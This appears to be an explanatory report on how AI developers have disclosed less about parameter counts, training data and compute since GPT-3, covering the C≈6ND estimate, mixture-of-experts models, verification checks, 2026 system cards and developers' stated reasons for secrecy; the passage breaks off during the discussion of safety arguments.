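# The decline in disclosed parameter counts, training compute and data for frontier AI models

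## Parameters, data and compute, and why outsiders want the figures

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers in the program, called parameters, until it predicts well. Three figures describe the scale of training: the number of parameters, the amount of text processed, and the amount of arithmetic this took, known as compute. OpenAI published all three for its model GPT-3 in 2020, but developers have since disclosed less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer give parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models.

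One short equation ties the three figures together, and much of what outsiders can do with them, or without them, follows from it.

### The three figures

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Developers measure training text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Training compute depends on the number of tokens the model processed, which can differ a good deal from the amount of text its developer collected. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for about 10 trillion training tokens in all. A "dataset size" in a model's documentation could mean either number.

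Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of operations rather than a speed. Some papers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Deriving C = 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard approximation relating the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and training compute (C).

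When a token passes forward through the network, nearly all the computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of parameters. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per parameter, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters.

Once the model has made a prediction, the training software goes back through the network layer by layer to work out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It uses the second result in the calculation for the layer before. Each of the two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N.

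Forward and backward together come to 6N operations per token. Over D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP in an appendix. The small gap is due to rounding, since the paper's calculation uses 174.6 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues got their figure from the same multiplication, so the match confirms only the arithmetic.

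The approximation ignores part of the cost of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. That part grows with the length of the context and not with N. On the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, its size relative to the rest is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so the omission comes to about 1.4%. With a context of some 147,000 tokens, a model of the same width would spend as much on this neglected part as on everything the formula counts. The formula is therefore safest for training on short passages. (The European Commission restates the condition with the number of parameters where Kaplan and colleagues have the width. Practically any language model would pass that version.)

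### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which many layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters of the other experts still take up memory and hold part of what the model has learned, but they add no arithmetic for that token. For a mixture of experts, N in the formula must therefore be the number of active parameters, those used for each token, rather than the total.

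The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active count, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the total count, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026) does the same calculation for Trinity Large, another mixture-of-experts model.

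| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × active × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

An outsider also cannot work out the active count from the total, because the ratio between them varies by model. The total is 18 times the active count for DeepSeek-V3 and 31 times for Trinity Large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a ratio of 33. A model's relative size therefore depends on which count is used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is nine times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters but less than a third of its size by active parameters.

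The active parameter count can even exceed the stored count. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) is about models that send each token through the same layers several times. Each pass uses those layers' parameters again, so the compute estimate has to count them every time.

### What the formula leaves out

N and D describe one model and the tokens it learned from. Developers spend compute on other things too.

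Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training run. The model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the answers requires computation on top of the training itself. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) puts generation at 2ND operations and the training update at 6ND, so each token the model writes and learns from takes 8N operations instead of 6N. Some methods also run each answer through a second model for comparison. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this as one more forward pass, bringing the total to 10N operations per token if the two models are the same size.

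Failed attempts can add far more compute. If the model needs R tries to produce one correct answer of D tokens, generation alone takes 2RND operations. At ten tries, that is 20N operations for each token kept, compared with 6N for training on it. An estimate based only on the number of tokens used in the update would therefore miss most of the compute.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, raises the same problem. The tokens count toward D when the new model trains on them, but 6ND leaves out the compute used to generate them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must include that compute unless the data is publicly accessible. This covers discarded samples too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100.

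A developer may train many trial models before settling on a design. The formula leaves out the compute used for these, because it counts only the N and D of the released model. The Commission also lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments, on the ground that these improve the final model "only through lessons learnt by humans".

A developer could honestly give three different compute figures for one model: one for the final training run, a larger one that also counts reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and an even larger one for the whole project. A published figure is hard to use unless the developer says what it covers.

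### Withholding one figure, and withholding two

Because C ≈ 6ND, any two of the figures determine the third. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count and compute but withheld the token count, a reader could have divided 3.14 × 10^23 by 6 × 175 billion to get 299 billion tokens. A developer who withholds one figure hides very little, provided the other two cover the same stage of training and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count includes only active parameters.

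If a developer withholds two of the three figures, outsiders cannot calculate them from the third alone. A compute figure of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, fits both a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens and one with 17.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

Outsiders can try to estimate missing figures by assuming how developers divide compute between model size and data. The usual assumption comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which estimated the best division for a given amount of compute. Its result is still used as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, although the paper's methods give different answers. For a model with 175 billion parameters, one method gives 4.3 trillion tokens and another gives 12 trillion.

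The rule can be far off when tested against published figures. From GPT-3's compute, it implies about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, each wrong by a factor of more than three. That test may be unfair because GPT-3 came before the rule, but the error is larger for one of the models in the European Commission's annex. That model has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. From its compute alone, the rule implies 33 billion parameters, about 55 times too many. Developers have good reason to train a small model on more data than the rule would give, because a small model is cheaper to run. An estimate based on the rule therefore depends partly on a guess about the developer's commercial priorities.

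### Who uses the figures

Researchers use these figures to compare models on equal terms. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) listed parameters, training tokens and compute for five families of models from OpenAI and Google, to see at what scale particular abilities appeared. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, took almost the same compute (5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP) because Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. Their parameter counts alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much compute each used.

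Other researchers want to know how much energy models use. For *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), OpenAI supplied measurements of GPT-3's total operations and of the speed and power draw of its chips. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) has to rely on whatever developers report in their papers and model cards, the documents they publish alongside a model.

Regulators use compute to decide which models a rule covers. The European Commission, for instance, uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP as part of its test for whether a model is "general-purpose". An inaccurate estimate of a model's compute can put it on the wrong side of such a threshold.

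The most demanding user of these figures would be a verifier, who checks what a developer or a state says about its training. If governments agreed to limit the compute used in any single training run, each party would declare its runs, and the verifier would have to decide whether to believe the declarations. Published figures would help the verifier decide.

If a developer publishes enough detail, a verifier can test its figures by calculating training compute in two ways. The European Commission describes the second, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. For DeepSeek-V3, the survey *LLMs4All* (2025) gives 2,048 chips running for 55 days, which comes to 2.70 million chip-hours, close to the 2.79 million in *Reasoning Beyond Limits*. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the larger number gives about 330 trillion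 operations a second for each chip. That is a believable rate, a third of the peak that the Commission's annex uses for Nvidia's H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived DeepSeek's H800s. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) ran a similar check with its own cost model, predicted about 2.5 million hours, and called the agreement "remarkably good".

This is evidence only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. A developer that wanted to understate a training run could invent a token count, a number of chips and a duration that satisfy the same equations. Verifiers can use the check to catch careless or physically impossible claims, but to catch a careful lie they need some evidence that the developer did not supply.

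Researchers also need published figures to test methods of estimating a model's size or compute from outside, because they can measure a method's error only on models whose true values are known. Stanford HAI explains that the research group Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from hardware or from architecture and data. Where it can do neither, it may infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. A figure that OpenAI publishes for one of its models can therefore help researchers estimate the compute of a competitor's model. A false figure, if researchers trusted it, would distort their estimates of other developers' models.

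### Three kinds of openness

People often run together three different things that a developer might do.

Public disclosure means publishing the figures for anyone to read, which a developer can do without releasing the model. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size, data and compute but kept its weights private and offered access over the internet.

Releasing open weights means letting people download a model's parameters, and it requires little other disclosure. Anyone with the files can count the parameters (N), and the design that comes with them shows how many are active. The files don't include the number of training tokens (D), so that number and the training compute (C) may stay unknown. The EU's legal exemptions for open-source models do not close this gap, because their condition on public availability, as the European Commission sets it out, covers the weights, the architecture and information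 on how to use the model, but not token counts or compute.

Confidential reporting means giving the figures only to a regulator. The European Commission undertakes to protect trade secrets in what it obtains from developers, so its officials may know a model's training compute when no researcher does. That can be enough to apply a threshold, but it doesn't help a scientist comparing models or a verifier from another country. Outsiders also can't calibrate an estimation method against figures they can't see.

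## What developers published about their models, from GPT-3 to 2026

OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts, training token counts and training compute for its flagship models with its March 2023 report on GPT-4. After GPT-3, Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind continued to publish detailed figures for their largest models into 2022, and some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, still do. Information about the sources of training text has become scarce more widely, even among open-weight developers.

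### GPT-3 in 2020

Besides GPT-3's size, token count and compute, Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate for all eight models in the series, the smallest of which has 125 million parameters. They also calculated the compute used to train nine models from other developers, including Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa. This calculation required each model's parameter count and number of training tokens.

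Their table of training data gives the size of each dataset and its share of the training run:

| Dataset | Share of training | Times GPT-3 saw it | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages found through links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia in English | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

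(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) OpenAI said it built the largest of these datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using data from 2016 to 2019. It kept pages that resembled text it considered good and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. It also trained more often on the datasets it rated highly, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

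Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's Books1 and Books2 datasets only as "two internet-based books corpora", without naming the sites or the titles. Together the two supplied about 48 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, or 8% each.

OpenAI used Nvidia V100 chips on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, but the paper doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run. Two passages on testing also mistakenly give the largest model's size as "200B".

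OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-2, released in 2019, than about GPT-3. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, had to estimate the number of tokens in GPT-2's training data by comparison with GPT-3's. The GPT-3 paper was unusually detailed for OpenAI, so any decline measured from 2020 starts from a high level of disclosure.

### Fuller figures in 2021 and 2022

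DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (December 2021), gives the model's size (280 billion parameters), the number of training tokens (300 billion), and more detail about data and hardware than the GPT-3 paper. One table lists the disk space, number of documents, tokens and training share for each of the six parts of the training collection, MassiveText. Web pages that DeepMind selected itself made up 48% of the training text, and books made up 27%. DeepMind was no clearer than OpenAI about the books, listing 4 million documents in the table only as "Books".

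DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 920 hours, which allows the same consistency check as for DeepSeek-V3. The formula 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which works out to 37 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 30% of the chip's top speed, so the figures are consistent.

In January 2022 Google published its own calculation of this kind for its conversational model LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) multiplies the number of TPU v3 chips (1,024) by the training time (57.7 days), the chip's top speed (123 trillion operations a second) and the share of that speed the chips achieved (56.5%). The result is 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took. Google also put the run's electricity use at 451 megawatt-hours. Readers can't do the same calculation from the GPT-3 paper, because it omits the number of chips, the training time and the achieved speed.

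DeepMind introduced its next large model, Chinchilla, in March 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. DeepMind used the MassiveText dataset again and published the new proportions of its subsets.

The paper's argument also relied on token counts that other developers had disclosed. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the largest dense model at the time, with 530 billion parameters. DeepMind pointed out that it was three times the size of GPT-3 but, like most large models, had trained on a similar amount of text, about 300 billion tokens. From this and its own experiments, DeepMind argued that developers were making their models too big for the amount of text they used.

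Google's PaLM, also from 2022, came with more information about its hardware than GPT-3 had. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a survey of neural networks in astronomy, quotes these details to estimate PaLM's carbon footprint. Google trained the 540-billion-parameter version on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 for another 336 hours, including downtime and repeated steps. At the 378.5 watts per chip that Google measured, those 8.4 million chip-hours used about 3,200 megawatt-hours, roughly two and a half times the 1,287 that *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* reports for GPT-3.

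### The GPT-4 report

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers GPT-4's capabilities, limitations and safety. It discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models, and that it was trained first to predict the next token and then with human feedback. It describes the training data only as publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

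The GPT-3 paper left out the number of chips without saying so. The GPT-4 report listed what OpenAI was leaving out, and the list covers every input to both ways of calculating compute.

OpenAI planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It would choose those parties itself, and the plan didn't require them to publish what they learned.

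*Inverse Scaling* (June 2023) lists estimated training compute for every model it tested except GPT-4, "for which numbers are not available". The list includes experimental models from Anthropic.

Some information was already missing before GPT-4. The estimates in *Inverse Scaling* leave out the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used for fine-tuning (the training after the main run) because it was hard to estimate. Fine-tuning was only a small fraction of the total at the time, so leaving it out made little difference. The omission would matter more for a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage.

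### The flagship models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure. The section is three paragraphs long. The first covers the data in one sentence, which states that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, and the third is a note about the scores of older models.

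OpenAI is far more exact about tests and safeguards, the main subject of the card. It reports, for example, that the model resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. For another test, it ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the end of September, OpenAI had updated the card to correct some health-related scores, clarify its alignment tests and add appendices on related products, but it had not added any figures on the scale of training.

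In the card, OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. OpenAI has not published that composition for Astra or for the model before it, so outsiders can't examine the explanation.

A separate document goes further on data. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages. On a form that offers three size ranges for each kind of data, OpenAI ticked the highest every time:

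- more than 10 trillion tokens of text
- more than 1 billion images
- more than 1 million hours of audio
- more than 1 million hours of video

These ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both GPT-3 and a model trained on thirty times as much text. The top range has no upper limit, so DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion training tokens, would be in the same range as Astra even if Astra's dataset were much larger.

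The top range also doesn't set a minimum for the number of tokens processed, since a developer doesn't have to train on everything it collects. DeepMind collected 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher and used 12.8% of them. The form has no field for parameters or compute, so a reader can't use it to estimate Astra's training compute.

The summary is similarly general about sources. Common Crawl is the only outside dataset that OpenAI names. In the part of the form for the most relevant web domains it crawled, OpenAI lists types of site, such as research repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. It does name the models of its own that generated some of the training data (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6), and it says it may use people's conversations with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to their privacy settings.

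Even the published dates are unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for software developers lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but according to the summary, web crawling continued until about May and some data dates from as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. The later data may have been used in stages after pretraining, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it postdates the cutoff. OpenAI also says the crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so someone else may have collected some of the pages.

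Still, the Astra summary gives more detail about training data than OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which mentions two broad categories. The summary also covers synthetic data, user data and a size range. Disclosure about data has therefore recovered a little since 2023, but it is well short of the GPT-3 paper, which gave a token count and a share of training for every dataset.

Anthropic's system cards have a similar balance. The contents list of the Claude Opus 5 card puts "Training data and process" on page 10, along with sections on crowd workers and usage policy, so the account of the training data takes up at most a page. In the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 card, the section on training data starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9. Most of that card covers safeguards, honesty, sabotage, the model's awareness of being tested, and the model's welfare.

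The data section is short and general. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic describes their training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, without naming sources or giving amounts. Anthropic also completed the EU form for Claude Opus 5 as its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 23 July. As with Astra, the form has fields for size ranges but not for parameters or compute.

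### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models disclose more, but the amount varies widely. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-known exception to the decline because DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to calculate its training compute in two ways.

The disclosure for the Swiss model Apertus is fuller still. The paper *Apertus* (2025) reports that the larger version has 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. The formula 6ND gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is 7% lower. The developers put the main run at around 6 million chip-hours and warn that this is too low, because it leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. They would allow about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, to repeat the run. Few developers explain what a chip-hour figure excludes, and here the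 exclusions could add almost 50%.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 downloadable models against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scoring of AI companies. The 27 models with open weights but little else met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for the 14 models whose developers also provide training code and either the data or the means to rebuild it. Some of that gap arises because access to code and data counts towards the score.

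DeepSeek-V3 met only five of the 24 criteria. Most of the criteria concern what a model learned from and how its developer prepared the text, and little of this may be known even when the model's size, number of training tokens and compute are.

Islam and Zaman also compared each model with the one before it in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's six successive releases scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Scores for Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9, then fell to 7 and 3, and those for Google's Gemma models fell from 5 to 4. But scores for Alibaba's Qwen models fell to 3 and then returned to 5, and those for the French company Mistral's models rose from 1 to 3.

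Meta's Llama 1 met ten criteria, Llama 2 met six and Llama 3.1 met eight, but these totals don't show which kinds of information changed. For Llama 1, in February 2023, Meta named its data sources and gave the proportion of training text from each. It published no equivalent for Llama 2 five months later. For Llama 3.1, in 2024, it gave proportions only for broad categories, though it explained its filtering much better and added information on hardware. Llama 3.1's documentation is therefore more useful than Llama 2's for reproducing Meta's methods, but Llama 1's is better for finding out whether a particular collection of books was in the training data.

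A lower score doesn't prove that a developer decided to hide something. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a company that reused its old dataset without saying so would lose points. Some comparisons are also uneven because a family can include smaller or specialised models. Another weakness is that a language model did the first round of scoring, and the second of the two human checkers could see the first one's decisions.

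The audit may also miss the worst cases, because with two exceptions Islam and Zaman included only models for which the developer had published a technical report or research paper. Other models without one were left out instead of receiving low scores. The Llama series in the audit ends at 3.1, so the rise from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 doesn't show what Meta did later. The absence of Llama 4 is not evidence of what Meta published about it, because the audit covers only selected models.

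### Which figures disappeared, and when

The table below compares seven models for which the record is clear. "Partly" means that the developer gave some of the information.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Data sources | Hardware and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Stated: 175 billion | Stated: 300 billion | Stated: 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Partly: shares for five datasets, two of them unexplained | Partly: type of chip |
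| Gopher | December 2021 | Stated: 280 billion | Stated: 300 billion | Stated: about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by 6ND | Stated: shares for six parts | Stated: 4,096 chips, 920 hours |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | Stated: 70 billion | Stated: 1.4 trillion | Stated: same as Gopher | Stated: same collection, new shares | Partly: types of chip |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Partly: two broad categories | Withheld |
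| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Stated: 671 billion total, 37 billion active | Stated: 14.8 trillion | Partly: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND | Partly: no full breakdown | Stated: 2,048 chips, 2.79 million chip-hours |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Stated: 70 billion | Stated: 15 trillion | Stated: 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP | Stated: enough to rebuild the data | Stated: about 6 million chip-hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Withheld | Partly: dataset above 10 trillion | Withheld | Partly: one named dataset, other sources by type | Withheld |

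Developers have stopped publishing parameter counts only for models that people can't download, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters. OpenAI stopped in March 2023. Google, which Stanford HAI also lists among the companies that have cut back on disclosure, still published PaLM's parameter count in 2022.

Developers of open-weight models still usually disclose how many tokens they trained on, though they could keep the number secret because the weights don't reveal it. In Islam and Zaman's audit, 23 of the 27 open-weight models met the criterion for data size.

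Developers leave compute figures incomplete more often than any others. Only two of the 41 models met the criterion for the compute of the final training run. Some developers gave chip-hours or a compute budget without explaining how they calculated it or which stage of training it covered. OLMo 2 earned credit for its compute figure, but OLMo 3 did not, even though the developers of the series publish their data and code. The missing information matters most for the later stages of training, which the 6ND estimate doesn't cover.

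Developers now disclose little about their data sources, even when they still publish the other figures. Only five of the 27 open-weight models met the criterion for explaining how the developer acquired its data, and none met the criterion for disclosing the mix of subject areas. Meta began disclosing less about its data between February and July 2023, around the time of the GPT-4 report, but continued to release weights. A count of companies that publish model sizes would not show this change.

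### Figures from outside the official documents

Parameter counts that executives mention in interviews or employees leak deserve less trust than those developers publish. They rarely come with a definition, so readers can't tell whether "a trillion parameters" means total or active parameters. The source may also be describing a planned model, or rounding up to impress investors.

Figures that a developer gives to researchers are better evidence, but their quality depends on how much the researchers publish about them. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* names OpenAI as the source of its GPT-3 measurements and lists the quantities OpenAI measured. *Inverse Scaling* uses compute figures for Gopher and Chinchilla that one person provided in private correspondence. Readers can't consult those messages, but for these two models they can compare the figures with 6ND.

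A figure can also gain authority as people repeat it. *Astronomia ex machina* cites the GPT-3 paper for a cluster of 10,000 V100 chips and calculates from this that training took about 311 hours. But in that paper, Brown and colleagues don't give the number of chips used for training, and they write that OpenAI used only part of the cluster. If training used 5,000 chips, the same calculation would give about 622 hours.

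## The reasons developers give for withholding the figures

In March 2023 OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, compute and data. Developers still give both reasons, but they cite competition more often. Outsiders suspect that developers also worry about copyright lawsuits, protecting a lead in computing power, and laws that apply above a set amount of training compute. These reasons apply to different figures. A company that fears lawsuits, for example, has reason to hide the names of its data sources but not its parameter count.

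### Competition

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites "the competitive landscape" and then safety as reasons for withholding the figures, but explains neither. The next day, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that nearly all of OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, 2023). He added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

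OpenAI has since given less explanation for withholding these figures. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers asked companies 100 questions about their flagship models. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the index, contains the company's answers for its reasoning model o3. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to the questions about dataset size, training compute, training time and the number of chips, and gave no reason. The index's criteria allowed companies to round the compute figure to one significant figure, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

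OpenAI also declined to say who supplied its computing power. It had named Microsoft Azure a year earlier, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's role had been public since the GPT-3 paper, so competitors would have learned nothing from the answer unless OpenAI had changed or added suppliers. OpenAI's refusal looks more like a habit of withholding information than a decision based on the risks of disclosing each figure.

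Anthropic nearly always gives the same reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 questions, its answer is that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Wan and colleagues attribute this wording to Anthropic, although their own team compiled the answers. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, this answer even covers which public datasets Anthropic used most. Other companies can generally obtain public datasets too, so the secret must be which ones Anthropic chose. Anthropic was still describing its training data as a "proprietary mix" in September 2026, when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5.

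Google's answers for Gemini 2.5 are easier to test, because it gave different reasons for different figures:

| What Google withheld | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and how Google acquired it | Attackers could plant harmful text in the data |
| Compute and architecture | Competitors could learn trade secrets or reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard method of reporting it |
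| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential business information |

The third reason is weak, because Google published LaMDA's electricity use in 2022 without waiting for a standard. Google also endorses the method for measuring compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found, but declines to publish the result. It does not claim that compute is hard to measure.

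Google argues that disclosing a FLOP total and a parameter count "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the architecture and the training data. The arithmetic supports this, because a model's parameter count can be estimated from its training compute and the size of its corpus. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens and training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP. If both figures describe the same model, and it was trained on the corpus once, dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 83 billion active parameters.

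This is a reason to withhold the second figure, but Google withholds the first as well. A compute total alone fits many combinations of model size and token count. The index asks for a total that covers every stage of training, including reinforcement learning, which would make it even harder for a rival to infer either number.

### What a rival could learn from each figure

A rival that knew a model's active parameter count could estimate how much the model costs to run, since each token takes about two operations per active parameter. The rival could then estimate the developer's profit on each answer and how far the developer could cut its prices. Rivals can already get some idea of the running cost from the price and speed of the service, but the price includes an unknown profit margin and the speed depends on the hardware.

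A token count is more useful for planning the next model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which drew on other companies' token counts, is the best example of a competitor learning from published figures. DeepMind still needed its own experiments to find a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. It published the result, so the other companies learned from it too.

The data mixture is probably the most valuable of these figures. GPT-3's table showed competitors which sources OpenAI valued enough to repeat and which it used only in part. A rival without this information would have to train trial models on different mixtures, and preparing the data is also expensive. IBM told the index that its small model Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, $2 million for finding good training settings and only $2 million for the final pretraining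 run. A competitor that could copy IBM's choices would save more than one that knew only how much compute the run took.

That may not hold for every company. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. The two companies may have categorized their spending differently, which could explain part of the gap between them.

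Secrecy protects a figure only if rivals can't work it out some other way. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to estimate the model's size and training data. It combined the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues with a chart OpenAI had published of how accurately its models predicted text as they grew, and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. The largest dataset anyone had reported until then had 1.4 trillion tokens.

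OpenAI has never published its own figure, but the estimate is almost certainly far too high. For a dense model, 6ND gives 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 9,000 times as much as GPT-3. At the speed DeepSeek-V3's chips achieved, 25,000 of them would have needed eleven years to do that much computation. So OpenAI's secrecy did prevent an accurate estimate, at least by outsiders with only one chart and a formula. A competing laboratory could probably do much better, since it can compare with its own training runs and may have hired people who worked on OpenAI's models. If so, secrecy is better at keeping the figures from researchers and regulators than from competitors.

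Still, the competition argument has some force for withholding the data mixture or a full set of figures, though it is weak for withholding only a rounded compute total. Google and OpenAI both published fuller figures before 2023, when large language models were mainly research projects, and Wan and colleagues connect the decline in disclosure with the field's move from research to commerce. That timing supports the view that competition is a real motive, regardless of how useful the figures would be to a rival.

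### Safety and security

Sutskever's safety argument was mostly about the future. He told Vincent that models were becoming more powerful and that at some point it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with them. It would then make sense, he said, not to disclose them.

The argument for withholding training figures has two parts. The first is about proliferation, since each published detail would spare other groups some failed experiments and could help more of them build a dangerous model. The second is about racing, since a company that learned how much compute a competitor had used might try to use more.

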